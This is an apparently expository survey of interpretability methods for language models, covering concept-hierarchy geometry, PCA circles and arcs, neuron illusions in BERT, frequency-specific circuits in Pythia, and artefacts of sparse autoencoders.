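They rely on the fourth row to argue that the right angle nevertheless reflects meaning. When each concept gets a separate random 70% of its words, the parent's sample no longer includes every word in the child's sample. For perpendicular words, p · c is still 1/M on average, but p · p rises to 1/(0.7M), so the cosine turns negative. If the child has 40% of the parent's words, the cosine is about −0.21, which fits the shuffled result. The cosine for Gemma's own vectors stays near zero because real animal words share a component, so any large sample of them gives nearly the same average. The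 held-out words had already shown this, so the fourth row adds little evidence that the model has a special way of encoding hierarchy.

Arithmetic alone would produce part of the right angle, even for real categories. If the vectors were plain averages and the children together made up the whole parent, then p · (c − p), averaged over the children in proportion to their size, would be exactly zero for any set of words. Park and colleagues' estimator is not a plain average, though they describe it as similar to one. It is therefore more informative to measure how far each child's value is from zero than to check whether the values average to zero.

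Another of their baselines is weaker evidence than it looks. When they replace the true parent with a randomly chosen concept, the cosine is far from zero, which they take as a sign that the right angle is not a by-product of high dimensions. But subtracting an unrelated vector always has this effect. For example, if the child c and the random parent r are perpendicular and equally long, the step c − r contains −r, and its cosine with r is −1/√2, or about −0.71.

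The published paper also reports an intervention in which adding the plant-to-animal direction to λ(x) raises the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 on average, while the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words change by only −0.06. Each change is the dot product of the added vector and a difference of word vectors, so it is the same for every text. The experiment therefore measures the same geometry again and does not test any of the layers that process the text. It also tests the direction on the words used to estimate it. Although the average reptile-versus-mammal change is small, its standard deviation across word pairs is 1.2, enough to change the odds for a particular reptile and mammal by a factor of more than three.

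In the published version, the simplex theorem is in an appendix, and the main text defines a category's representation as a polytope, the solid whose corners are the concept vectors. Any set of points has such a solid, so no data could contradict the definition. A more demanding prediction is that each category's words cluster at the matching corner. Testing this requires held-out words, for the same reason as before.

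The method covers only the output vectors, a narrower scope than "how language models represent concepts" suggests. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) note in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* that the method also cannot handle concepts longer than one token, such as the fact that Babe Ruth was a baseball player.

### Hierarchies from word counts

The similarity between "mammal" and "bird" disappears under shuffling, so the word lists alone do not produce it, but it still needs an explanation. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, propose one that does not involve any mechanism for hierarchy. They start from the observation that words closer together in WordNet appear near each other in text more often. They measure this association with

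M = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½(P_ij + P_i P_j))

where P_ij is the probability of finding words i and j in the same stretch of text, and P_i and P_j are their separate probabilities. M is positive if the two appear together more often than chance would predict. On average it falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between the words in the WordNet tree.

Older methods such as word2vec build word vectors from co-occurrence alone. Nava and Wyart prove that, if the association between two words depends only on their distance in a regular tree, the main directions of variation in such vectors separate the broad branches first and the finer ones later. In their example of organisms, one direction separates animals from plants, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. Word2vec vectors and Gemma's unembeddings both matched this prediction much better with their true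 labels than with shuffled ones.

They then applied Park and colleagues' test to vectors computed from the fitted exponential curve, without any language model. The step from parent to child was again nearly perpendicular to the parent, including when each concept used a separate 70% of its words.

The artificial vectors are consistent with the claim that Gemma's word vectors reflect the taxonomy, because the tree sets every association and so builds the taxonomy into them. They do undercut the inference that the right angles exist because the model needs to change "animal" without disturbing "mammal" and "bird". Nava and Wyart go further and conclude that function does not drive this organisation. Their experiments show that word statistics are enough to produce it, but not whether the model also uses it.

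### Arcs, waves and circles

Principal component analysis (PCA) can also produce shapes that are easy to misread. It finds the direction in which a set of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Researchers plot the points along the first two or three of these directions to picture a space with thousands of dimensions.

Suppose that each of the four seasons has a unit vector, and that the dot product is s between neighbouring seasons and t between opposite ones. After subtracting the average, PCA finds two directions with variance proportional to 1 − t and one with variance proportional to 1 − 2s + t. The first two place spring, summer, autumn and winter at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), which is a circle in calendar order. These are the leading components whenever s is greater than t, so the circle requires only that neighbouring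 seasons be more alike than opposite ones.

The same holds for longer cycles. If similarity depends only on the distance around a ring, the components are sine and cosine waves. If similarity also falls off smoothly with distance, the slowest waves usually come first. For a sequence with two ends, such as the years of a century, the first component rises from one end to the other, and the second is high at both ends and low in the middle. Plotted against each other, these two components form an arc. Later components oscillate increasingly fast, even though the data has no oscillation in it.

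Researchers in other fields found this problem first. Novembre and Stephens showed in 2008 that waves in maps of human genetic variation, which earlier researchers had interpreted as traces of ancient migrations, also arise when genetic similarity simply declines with distance. Shinn later described "phantom oscillations" that PCA produces from smooth recordings with no rhythm.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, apply this mathematics to language. They found that how often two months appear together in Wikipedia depends mainly on the interval between them, and that the association falls off roughly exponentially. From this they derived the coordinates that the months should have, with no reference to any network's internal workings. The amplitude of the wave that completes n cycles in a year is proportional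 to

√( 2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²) )

where σ sets how slowly the association falls off. The slowest wave is the largest, which makes the first two components a circle. For years, the theory predicts an arc with ripples. Both predictions closely matched word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of a large language model.

Such a circle can come from a tiny table of counts. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) reports a circle of months from a 12 × 12 table of co-occurrences in 17 million words of Wikipedia. The third and fourth components form another circle, which the months go around twice a year. Because "may" is usually a verb, keeping only the 16% of its occurrences that looked like the month raised the agreement with theory, measured by cosine, from 0.90 to 0.96.

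Karkada and colleagues also deleted every sentence in which two months appear together, and the circle survived in embeddings of moderate dimension. They attribute this to the many other words whose use varies with the season. Words for snow, for example, would still connect December to January.

Unlike the simplex, a circle with the days of the week in calendar order is unlikely to arise by chance, because seven days can go round a circle in 360 different orders, ignoring direction and starting point. The strength of this evidence depends on how the researcher found the plane of the circle. Seven points in general position form a simplex, and a linear map can send the corners of a simplex anywhere. A probe trained to place the average vectors of the seven days on a circle could therefore succeed for any order of the days. PCA does not use the order, so finding calendar order in its leading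 components is better evidence.

### Whether the model uses the weekday circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) reported the best-known circles in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B arithmetic problems about weekdays and months, such as which day comes two days after Monday. The first two principal components showed a circle in many layers, though not all. They also found a clear circle of weekdays in a plane they identified by clustering features from a sparse autoencoder.

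They also manipulated the circle in these representations, which systematically changed the models' behaviour. This is evidence that the models use the circle, which neither a plot nor word statistics alone can provide. The intervention also goes further than Park and colleagues' because changing activations in a middle layer affects what later layers compute.

An effect at the positions of the seven days does not establish that the model uses the whole circle. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested the points between the days. They averaged the activations for each weekday and drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages, so the points between days were interpolated rather than observed. They then moved the activation in an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B along this curve in equal steps. The output hardly changed near each weekday and changed rapidly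 in between.

Gupta and colleagues next measured how much a very small change at each point affects a late layer. The effect was smallest at the seven weekdays, and these insensitive regions extended inwards and outwards from the curve like the spokes of a wheel. The model has seven separate weekday tokens to output, which could make any representation look discrete, so they also excluded those tokens from the measured output. The sevenfold pattern became weaker but did not disappear.

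If the curve were a continuous scale of time, points between Monday and Tuesday would most naturally correspond to times of day. Engels and colleagues had found that early hours shift a weekday's representation towards the previous day and late hours towards the next. Gupta and colleagues found the same tendency with sentences giving an hour and a day, but the shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Almost all the variation between hours (99.8%) lay outside the plane of the circle. Moving an activation along the curve barely changed the hour that the model predicted for a train's departure, but moving it along the part of the difference between "late" and "early" that lies outside that plane changed the prediction by one to two hours.

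The gaps between the weekday clusters were also empty in ordinary text. In tens of thousands of web excerpts ending in a weekday, the activations formed seven clusters, and different contexts moved all seven together without rotating them. The calendar order of the clusters is real, and the model responds to which cluster an activation is in, but curve-fitting added the line that makes them look like a ring.

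## Patterns created by the choice of inputs

The weekday clusters persisted in ordinary web text, but other patterns disappear when the researcher switches to a different kind of text. This can happen with the meaning of a single neuron or with a whole circuit, because researchers find circuits by running a network on inputs they have selected.

### One neuron with three meanings

In an early example, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from Quora questions, two collections of Wikipedia text and a collection of novels. BERT's last layer produced 768 numbers for each sentence, and they treated each number as the value of a neuron. For a given neuron, they read the ten sentences in a dataset that gave it the highest values.

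Neuron 221's top sentences followed different patterns in different collections of text. Those from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, which made the neuron seem easy to interpret. Those from one of the Wikipedia collections began with a date and described an event, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. Those from the novels described people taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

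Many other neurons behaved the same way. Annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-scoring or random. Two annotators both saw a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons but in only 14% of the random sets, so they were not imagining patterns everywhere. However, they also saw patterns in 82% of the sets of top-scoring sentences for random directions in the 768-dimensional space. On average, annotators found 2.5 distinct meanings per neuron across the four datasets.

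Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes. First, the datasets occupy separate regions of BERT's activation space, so the sentences furthest along a direction in one dataset may not resemble those furthest along it in another. Second, sentences on similar subjects lie close together within each region. The ten highest-scoring sentences for a direction are often close together too, so they share a subject even if the direction has no meaning of its own. Third, annotators differ in how readily they see patterns. One found 23 patterns in 40 directions, while another found 40 patterns in 25 directions.

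One test of the role of neighbourhoods compared the distances among top sentences with the distances between nearest neighbours. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the match was weak, but it was better for directions with a visible pattern (0.026) than for those without one (0.010).

Some directions kept a meaning across datasets. The researchers sorted each dataset into fifths by a neuron's activation and checked whether a token became steadily more or less common from one fifth to the next. For about 1.6% of neuron–token pairs, the token's frequency rose steadily in all four datasets or fell steadily in all four. If the datasets had been independent, the rates in each would predict only about 0.06%. *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), a later survey, restates both the illusion and the evidence for lasting directions, and notes that the methods it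 reviews examine only a limited number of top-ranked neurons.

### Circuits for rare and common words

A researcher might extract one circuit from text with rare words and another from text with common words, find that they differ, and conclude that the model handles rare words with a separate mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this inference by varying word frequency while keeping the task the same. They use the term phantom specialisation for circuits that differ in structure between groups of inputs but perform the same computation.

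The main task is copying. A prompt contains six words, then ten unrelated words, then the first five words again, and the model has to continue with the sixth. The researchers chose all the words at random, so the rule is the same whether the words are rare or common.

They used five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models. Pythia's training text is public, so they could count how often each token occurs in it. They divided the vocabulary into frequency bands of equal width on a logarithmic scale, each covering a 3.5-fold range. The four main bands have midpoints from about 2.4 to 100 occurrences per million tokens. A fifth condition, the control, samples words from all four bands, weighted by their frequency in training.

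Rare tokens also tend to be longer and to start with a capital letter, and either property could affect the circuits. The researchers therefore kept only whole lower-case words in unaccented Latin letters and gave every band the same number of words of each length, which left 703 words per band. An even rarer band had only 97 suitable words, so they analysed it separately. Matching cannot remove everything that correlates with frequency, such as which other words a word usually appears with.

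For each model and condition, they drew three independent sets of fresh sequences and extracted a circuit from each set, which gave 75 circuits across five models and five conditions. The repeated draws show how much circuits differ even when the band stays the same.

The nodes of these circuits are attention heads and MLPs, and an edge is a connection through which one component reads another's output. An algorithm called ACDC starts with the whole network and tries to remove edges one at a time. To remove an edge, it patches in the value from a corrupted prompt, in which random words from the same band replace the second copy of the five-word sequence. It discards edge e for good if

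D(full model, circuit without e) − D(full model, circuit with e) < τ

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of output probabilities is from another, and τ is a small threshold. (The paper's formula omits the subtraction. But the finished circuits have divergences of 0.21 to 0.71 while τ is below 0.002, so the threshold must apply to the increase at each step.) The researchers chose τ for each model on the control condition and then used it for every band, so that tuning could not create differences between bands.

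The circuits passed the usual checks. In the four larger models, each one recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy on its own band, and removing it cut accuracy to almost zero.

### Different edges, similar accuracy

Overlap in this table is the number of edges that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Edges, low-frequency band | Edges, very-high-frequency band |
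|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 389 | 419 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 1,451 | 1,331 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 3,976 | 3,296 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 967 | 847 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 2,567 | 2,024 |

In every model, circuits from the same word-frequency band overlap more than circuits from different bands, and the confidence intervals for the gap exclude zero. In the four larger models, circuits for the rarest words are larger than those for the most common words. On their own, these results look like specialisation by frequency.

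But the gaps in overlap are at most 0.032. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band have less than 40% of their edges in common, so repeating the extraction changes far more edges than changing the band does. The differences in size were also not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, though the test has little power with three draws per band.

The researchers ran every circuit on test inputs from every condition to find out whether the structural differences matter. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92.1% accuracy on the two more common bands, while circuits from the common bands reached only 71.7% on the rarer ones. This comparison does not isolate the effect of specialisation, because rare words are harder for these circuits and the circuits for rare words keep more of the network.

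Let A(i, j) be the accuracy of a circuit from condition i on inputs from condition j. If circuits are specialised, the circuit from j should do better on inputs from j than circuits from elsewhere do. This own-condition advantage is

average over j of [ A(j, j) − average over i ≠ j of A(i, j) ]

Every set of inputs and every circuit has equal weight on both sides of the subtraction, so differences in difficulty and circuit size cancel if their effects add up. Bayat Makou and colleagues found an advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points, depending on the model.

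Averaging over neighbouring bands could dilute a real effect. Comparing only the two rarer bands with the two more common ones, using the paper's accuracies, gives circuits an advantage of 2.2 to 4.9 points on their own band. In Pythia-1.4B, for example, circuits average 86.8% on their own band and 81.9% on the bands in the other group. Most of the 20-point asymmetry therefore comes from difficulty and circuit size.

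The researchers attribute the remaining advantage to their way of removing edges, because the advantage disappears when they set the removed values to zero instead. This is weak evidence. Zeroing leaves the circuits of the three largest models with almost no accuracy to compare. The advantage also vanishes in Pythia-160M, where some accuracy remains. When the researchers substituted average values, the advantage was no longer statistically significant, but in the three largest models it was larger, at about 5 to 7 points. Frequency could still have a small effect on the circuits.

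### What the circuits share

The edges shared by all five conditions recover 71% of full circuit accuracy in the smallest model and only 14% in the largest. But in the four models with more than 70 million parameters, the edges that appear in at least three of the five conditions close at least 99% of the remaining gap.

For example, suppose a signal can travel along edge a or edge b, and either is enough. ACDC can remove one with little effect but must then keep the other. If the effect of removing a falls just below τ in one band and just above it in another, the first band's circuit will keep b and the second's will keep a. Each circuit works on both bands, but the edges they share include neither a nor b, so those edges alone do not work. If three circuits out of five keep a, the majority core contains it and works. Méloux and colleagues had already found many equally valid circuits in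 toy networks.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also report a ratio called transfer efficiency. They start with the edges common to all conditions, add edges from one band's circuit, and divide the average accuracy gain on the other conditions by the gain on that band. The ratio ranged from 81% to 97%. They describe the added edges as those found in only one condition. In every model, however, the gain equals the whole accuracy gap between the common edges and the complete circuit, so the added edges were probably all of the circuit's edges outside the common set. If so, the ratio measures how well whole circuits transfer and does not isolate the edges unique to one band.

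Another test, an interchange intervention, does not depend on circuits. The researchers took the residual stream at the last position of a prompt from one band and put it into a run on a prompt from another band. In the four larger models, the output matched the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time for every pair of bands. Success rates for swaps between bands and swaps within a band differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. These figures come from late layers, such as layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M, where the model has probably already found the word to copy. They are good evidence that the answer takes the same form for rare and common words, but weaker evidence that the model finds it in the same way.

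Frequency did affect when the model settled on an answer. The researchers read off a provisional prediction at every layer, and it settled on the final answer later for rare words, about seven layers later in Pythia-1.4B, which has 24. They could not identify the cause. A probe could also identify a prompt's frequency band from the activations, even though circuits from different bands are nearly interchangeable.

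### Edges that the algorithm did not select

All the circuit accuracies so far come from edge-level evaluation, which keeps only the edges that ACDC selected. Source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, most circuit studies use this component-level evaluation.

The two methods can give very different results because components have many outgoing edges. Pythia-1.4B has 24 layers, each with 16 heads and one MLP. A head in the first layer has 392 outgoing edges, one to each of the 17 components in the 23 later layers and one to the output. If ACDC selects only one of them, source-level evaluation also restores the other 391, some of which may carry signals that the selected edges leave out.

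Source-level evaluation inflated accuracy most for the edges common to all five conditions in Pythia-1.4B. Their accuracy was about 12% at edge level and about 97% at source level, a difference of 85 percentage points. In Pythia-70M the difference was 22 points. Source-level evaluation can therefore make an incomplete set of edges look like a working circuit. It also makes transfer tests too easy. If a circuit for common words succeeds on rare words only because the evaluation restored edges it lacked, its success is not evidence of a shared mechanism.

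### Two more tasks

Finding little specialisation in the copying task could also mean that the method cannot detect it. The researchers therefore built a positive control, a case in which they knew that two mechanisms existed. They trained ten small transformers on prompts that begin with one of two cues. Under one cue, the model must find an earlier occurrence of the last word and copy the word that followed it. Under the other, it must answer with the last word's partner from a table it memorised in training.

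Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, disabling the attention heads in three of the four layers damaged copying but not recall of the memorised table, and disabling the MLPs in those layers did the reverse. The circuit analysis used only these six models. Circuits transferred almost perfectly between draws of the same rule, but a circuit's accuracy fell to 58% on the other rule, where guessing between the two rules' answers would give 50%.

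The researchers also repeated the main comparison on subject–verb agreement, using nouns from three frequency bands matched for word length. After a prompt such as "The curtains near the scaffold", the model has to prefer "are" to "is" even though the nearest noun is singular.

| Task | Overlap, same condition | Overlap, different conditions | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying rare or common words | 0.39 to 0.80 | 0.37 to 0.76 | 0.81 to 0.97 |
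| Agreement with rare or common nouns | 0.59 to 0.91 | 0.54 to 0.84 | 0.94 to 0.99 |
| Copying or using a memorised table | 0.79 | 0.21 | −0.06 |

In the agreement task, only Pythia-410M had an own-band advantage that survived correction for multiple tests, of 1.9 percentage points. Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions again recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. Circuits for rare words had been larger in four models on the copying task, but they were not consistently larger on agreement, the next task the researchers tried, so the pattern does not hold in general. In Pythia-160M, the agreement circuits for rare words averaged 92 edges, against 109 for the most common of the matched bands.

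The positive control was an easy case because the researchers included only models in which they had already confirmed a clean separation. It shows that their method can detect two largely separate mechanisms, but the method might still miss two that share most of their components, which may be more common in models trained on ordinary text.

### Differences the tests could miss

The copying test had an 80% chance of detecting an own-band advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. These figures are approximate because the calculation treats the 15 comparisons per model as independent, although they come from only three draws. The researchers also tried a second extraction method, EAP-IG, which ranks edges by estimated importance and selected largely different edges from ACDC. Its circuits had an own-band advantage of at most 4.6 points, but they needed 1.5 to 5 times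 as many edges as ACDC's to reach half of the model's accuracy. The experiments can therefore rule out a large average advantage more reliably than a small one.

The transfer tests also leave finer specialisation untested. ACDC keeps or removes each edge at all positions in the prompt together. If the model used the same edge at one position for rare words and at another for common words, a transferred circuit would keep the edge at both positions and appear to work equally well. The researchers estimated how the importance of shared edges was spread over the five positions that the corruption changes, and found that the distributions were slightly but reliably more similar within a band than between bands. They did not run a transfer test with separate circuits for each position.

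They also did not divide up the components themselves. Since attention heads are polysemantic, two bands could use the same edges to transmit different information. Franco and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this possibility. They found that circuits for a single task vary with the prompt template and that one head can carry different signals in different templates.

### Identical loops from different prompts

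The opposite mistake is to assume that identical outputs come from one mechanism. Language models sometimes get stuck repeating a phrase, and researchers have usually treated this as a single phenomenon. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) compared two sets of prompts that led to the same loops. Mahaut and Franzon gave Pythia models the first 50 characters of ordinary sentences and always took the most likely next token. In Pythia-1.4B, 82% of 16,000 openings led to a loop. For each loop, they then wrote a second prompt that was just the looping phrase written twice, and the model kept repeating it.

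After an ordinary opening, the model gave the looping tokens a high probability from the start. After a copied phrase, the probability began low and rose as the phrase was repeated. Mahaut and Franzon also estimated whether each attention head made the loop more likely to continue or to break. One head in Pythia-1.4B promoted continuing after ordinary openings and breaking after copied phrases, and another promoted the loop only after copied phrases. Two heads promoted both kinds of loop, but after ordinary openings they became strongly active only at about the second cycle. This suggests that a loop after an ordinary opening triggers the copying mechanism once the text contains enough repetition.

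Bayat Makou and colleagues cite this study as an example of genuine specialisation. It may be one, but Mahaut and Franzon did not disable any heads or run a circuit from one kind of prompt on the other. Their evidence about heads concerns differences in which components contribute, and differences of that kind proved misleading in the copying task. The two kinds of prompt also differ in how much repetition the model has already processed, and the differences in confidence shrink in later cycles.

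Testing whether a network uses different circuits for different inputs requires evaluating every circuit on every kind of input. For the loops, a researcher could match natural-loop and copied-phrase prompts for the number of repetitions already in the text, extract several circuits from each kind, and run each circuit at edge level on both kinds. If the circuits from each kind could not continue prompts of the other kind, this would be good evidence of two mechanisms. If they worked about as well on the other kind, the differences between heads would be no better evidence of two mechanisms than the differences between circuits for rare and common words. Failure in only one direction would be ambiguous, because the larger circuit may contain everything the smaller one needs.

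## Categories produced by sparse autoencoders

The comparison of circuits for rare and common words depended on frequency bands that the researchers chose. A sparse autoencoder doesn't require predefined categories, but researchers still choose its training objective, the size of its dictionary and how many entries it can use at once. If its categories depend on those choices, researchers are still influencing the categories, but at an earlier stage.

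### The objective and its assumptions

A sparse autoencoder consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a list f of m numbers, most of them zero and none of them negative. The decoder rebuilds x as a weighted sum of m directions, with the numbers in f as weights:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m + b_dec

Here σ is the function that sets most of the list to zero. Researchers call each entry, together with its direction, a latent, and a latent is active on an input if its number is above zero. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the quantity that training minimises as

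‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

plus, in some designs, a term that revives latents which have stopped firing. The first part is the reconstruction error. S penalises lists that are not sparse, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. In the ReLU design, S is the sum of the numbers in f. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent and penalises the number of active latents. TopK has no penalty and keeps only the k largest numbers for each input, while BatchTopK keeps k per input on average.

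This objective assumes linearity and sparsity, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi pointed out, and also that a dictionary of size m is about right. It contains no term for meaning or for how the network later uses x. Training returns m directions whether or not the assumptions hold.

A low reconstruction error doesn't show that the latents match whatever produced the data. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on artificial data that satisfied all the assumptions. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, added up about 20 of them for each data point, and gave four autoencoder designs the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When some directions were much more common than others, as is realistic, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, so their reconstruction scores didn't show which had recovered more of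 the true directions. TopK recovered 43% of them and the other three designs recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones.

### Which concepts an encoder can isolate

The encoder also restricts which sets of activations a latent can respond to. In the ReLU and JumpReLU designs, a latent is active when a weighted sum of the activations exceeds a threshold, so it responds to everything on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose a network represents three concepts as lengths 1, 2 and 3 along one direction. A latent that is active at 2 but not at 1 will also be active at 3, so the middle concept cannot have its own latent.

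Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, worked out such restrictions for three designs:

| Design | Region where a latent is active | Handles concepts that no flat boundary separates | Handles concepts with different numbers of dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | One side of a flat boundary | No | Yes |
| JumpReLU | One side of a flat boundary | No | Yes |
| TopK | Several pyramid-shaped regions | Yes, if they differ in angle | No |

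A TopK autoencoder keeps only the k most active latents for each input, so the region where a latent is active depends on the other latents and can have a more flexible shape. But k is the same for every input, which suits a network whose concepts all take up the same number of dimensions. This doesn't seem to be true of real networks, since weekdays lie in a plane and other concepts seem to need only a line.

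In experiments on synthetic data and real activations, Hindupur and colleagues found that the designs missed concepts that broke their assumptions. Their new design, SpaDE, allows for both properties and recovered concepts the others had missed. This helps researchers who already know how the network arranges its concepts, but they usually use an autoencoder to find that out. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, a 2026 paper by Bhalla and colleagues, contrasts sparse autoencoders with dictionaries that use points instead of directions and rebuild each activation as a weighted average of a few of those points.

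### Dictionaries of different sizes

Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2023 that a latent for base64 text (a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters) split into three in a larger dictionary, including one for letters and one for digits. This effect is called feature splitting. If it were the only change with size, a larger dictionary would just be a more detailed version of a smaller one.

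Leask and colleagues asked whether latents are canonical units, which they define as unique, complete and indivisible. They trained eight dictionaries, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. They then added latents from larger dictionaries to smaller ones, a method they call stitching. A latent that lowers the reconstruction error adds information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that raises the error duplicates information it already had.

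A latent counted as new if its cosine with every direction in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7, a rule used because trying every combination would have taken too long. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary were new relative to the dictionary half its size. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and its cosine with its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary was only about 0.3. On inputs where that latent was active, the larger dictionary's error was 0.29 higher than elsewhere and the smaller one's was 0.59 higher.

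Larger dictionaries also merge features into single latents. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes separately. Six latents can describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time. With nine latents, one for each combination, only one is active at a time. If the directions for "blue" and "square" are perpendicular and have length 1, the ReLU penalty on a blue square is 1 + 1 = 2 with separate latents. A merged latent of length 1 points along (blue + square)/√2 and has an activation of √2, so the penalty falls to about 1.41. Both versions reconstruct the input perfectly, so the merged one has the lower loss, even though the network represents colour and shape separately.

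Leask and colleagues looked for merged latents by training a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of one of their dictionaries. This meta-dictionary had 2,304 entries and used about four to describe each direction. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

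The meta-dictionary's entries are not canonical units either. It has the same kind of objective as the original dictionary, researchers chose its size, and it explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. Its entries are probably not an accident of the second training run, though, because they resemble the latents of a similarly sized dictionary trained directly on GPT-2. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to choose a dictionary size that suits the task.

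### Feature absorption

The tendency to merge latents can also leave gaps in a category. Since "short" starts with S, a dictionary could activate one latent for "starts with S" and another for "short" whenever the word appears. The sparsity penalty is lower if the "short" latent includes the "starts with S" direction and the general latent stays off for that word. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*.

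In a toy case, a sparse autoencoder with a dictionary of four latents was trained on data with four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When the second feature occurred only together with the first, the latent for the first stopped firing whenever the second was present, and the latent for the second pointed along the sum of the two. One of the resulting categories was therefore "the first feature without the second", even though the features were linear and sparse and the dictionary was the right size.

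"A is for Absorption" examines Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models. In layer 3, latent 6510 appears to detect tokens that start with S, but it doesn't fire on "short". Latent 1085 fires instead. The direction of latent 1085 has a cosine of 0.12 with a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires on "short" about five times as strongly as latent 6510 does on the tokens it detects, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

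Chanin and colleagues prompted the model to name the first letter of "short" and set latents to zero one at a time. Latent 1085 had by far the largest effect on the answer. When they removed the part of its direction along the probe, the latent no longer had a significant effect. The model does use first-letter information for "short", so the exception comes from the autoencoder's dictionary rather than the model.

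A category's boundaries also depend on the sparsity setting. In dictionaries with few active latents, the first-letter latents seldom fired on wrong tokens but missed many right ones. With many active latents, they missed fewer right tokens but fired on more wrong ones. No dictionary matched an ordinary probe, and changing the size or sparsity did not eliminate absorption. This matters most to anyone who wants to use a latent to detect something like deception, since the latent may fail to fire in cases that nobody thought to check.

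### Different seeds, different latents

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 latents, on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M. They used the same data in the same order and changed only the seed, which determines the random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose then paired the latents of the two autoencoders one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

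By this standard, 42% of the latents were shared. In an autoencoder with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Across nine autoencoders trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in any one appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these had sensible descriptions, such as "definite articles in legal language".

Larger dictionaries and larger values of k reduced the overlap between latents learned from different seeds, while longer training increased it. ReLU autoencoders shared more latents across seeds than TopK ones, which may explain why Braun and colleagues found training robust to a change of seed in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024). Earlier studies that found over 90% of latents shared used ReLU and smaller dictionaries.

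Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated the experiment with 96 seeds on layer 7 of GPT-2. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other runs contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it, and unstable if at most 5% did. With TopK and k = 64, about 52% of latents were stable and 10% unstable. Training on up to 10 billion tokens lowered the unstable share only to about 8%. A ReLU dictionary of similar sparsity had 81% stable latents and 0.3% unstable ones, but it explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for the TopK dictionary.

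An unstable latent may still reflect something in the network. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features in a single plane. Latents for the other 80 reappeared in almost every run, but latents for those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many different sets of directions can describe a crowded plane about equally well, so each run produces a different set, although every run recovers the plane.

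In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by one run's unstable latents also approximated those of other runs well. But these latents occupy far more than a plane. Their effective dimension is about 60% of that of the whole space, compared with 80% for stable latents. Regions that large from two different runs would overlap a good deal anyway, and Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable latent arises in this way.

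### Labels written by a language model

Dictionaries are too large for people to label by hand, so researchers usually have a language model describe each latent from passages that activate it, often only those that activate it most strongly. This adds a second layer of categories, because the description is limited to concepts the labelling model can express. A label based on the strongest activations may also not fit weaker ones, just as patterns in the top sentences for BERT neurons in one dataset did not hold in another.

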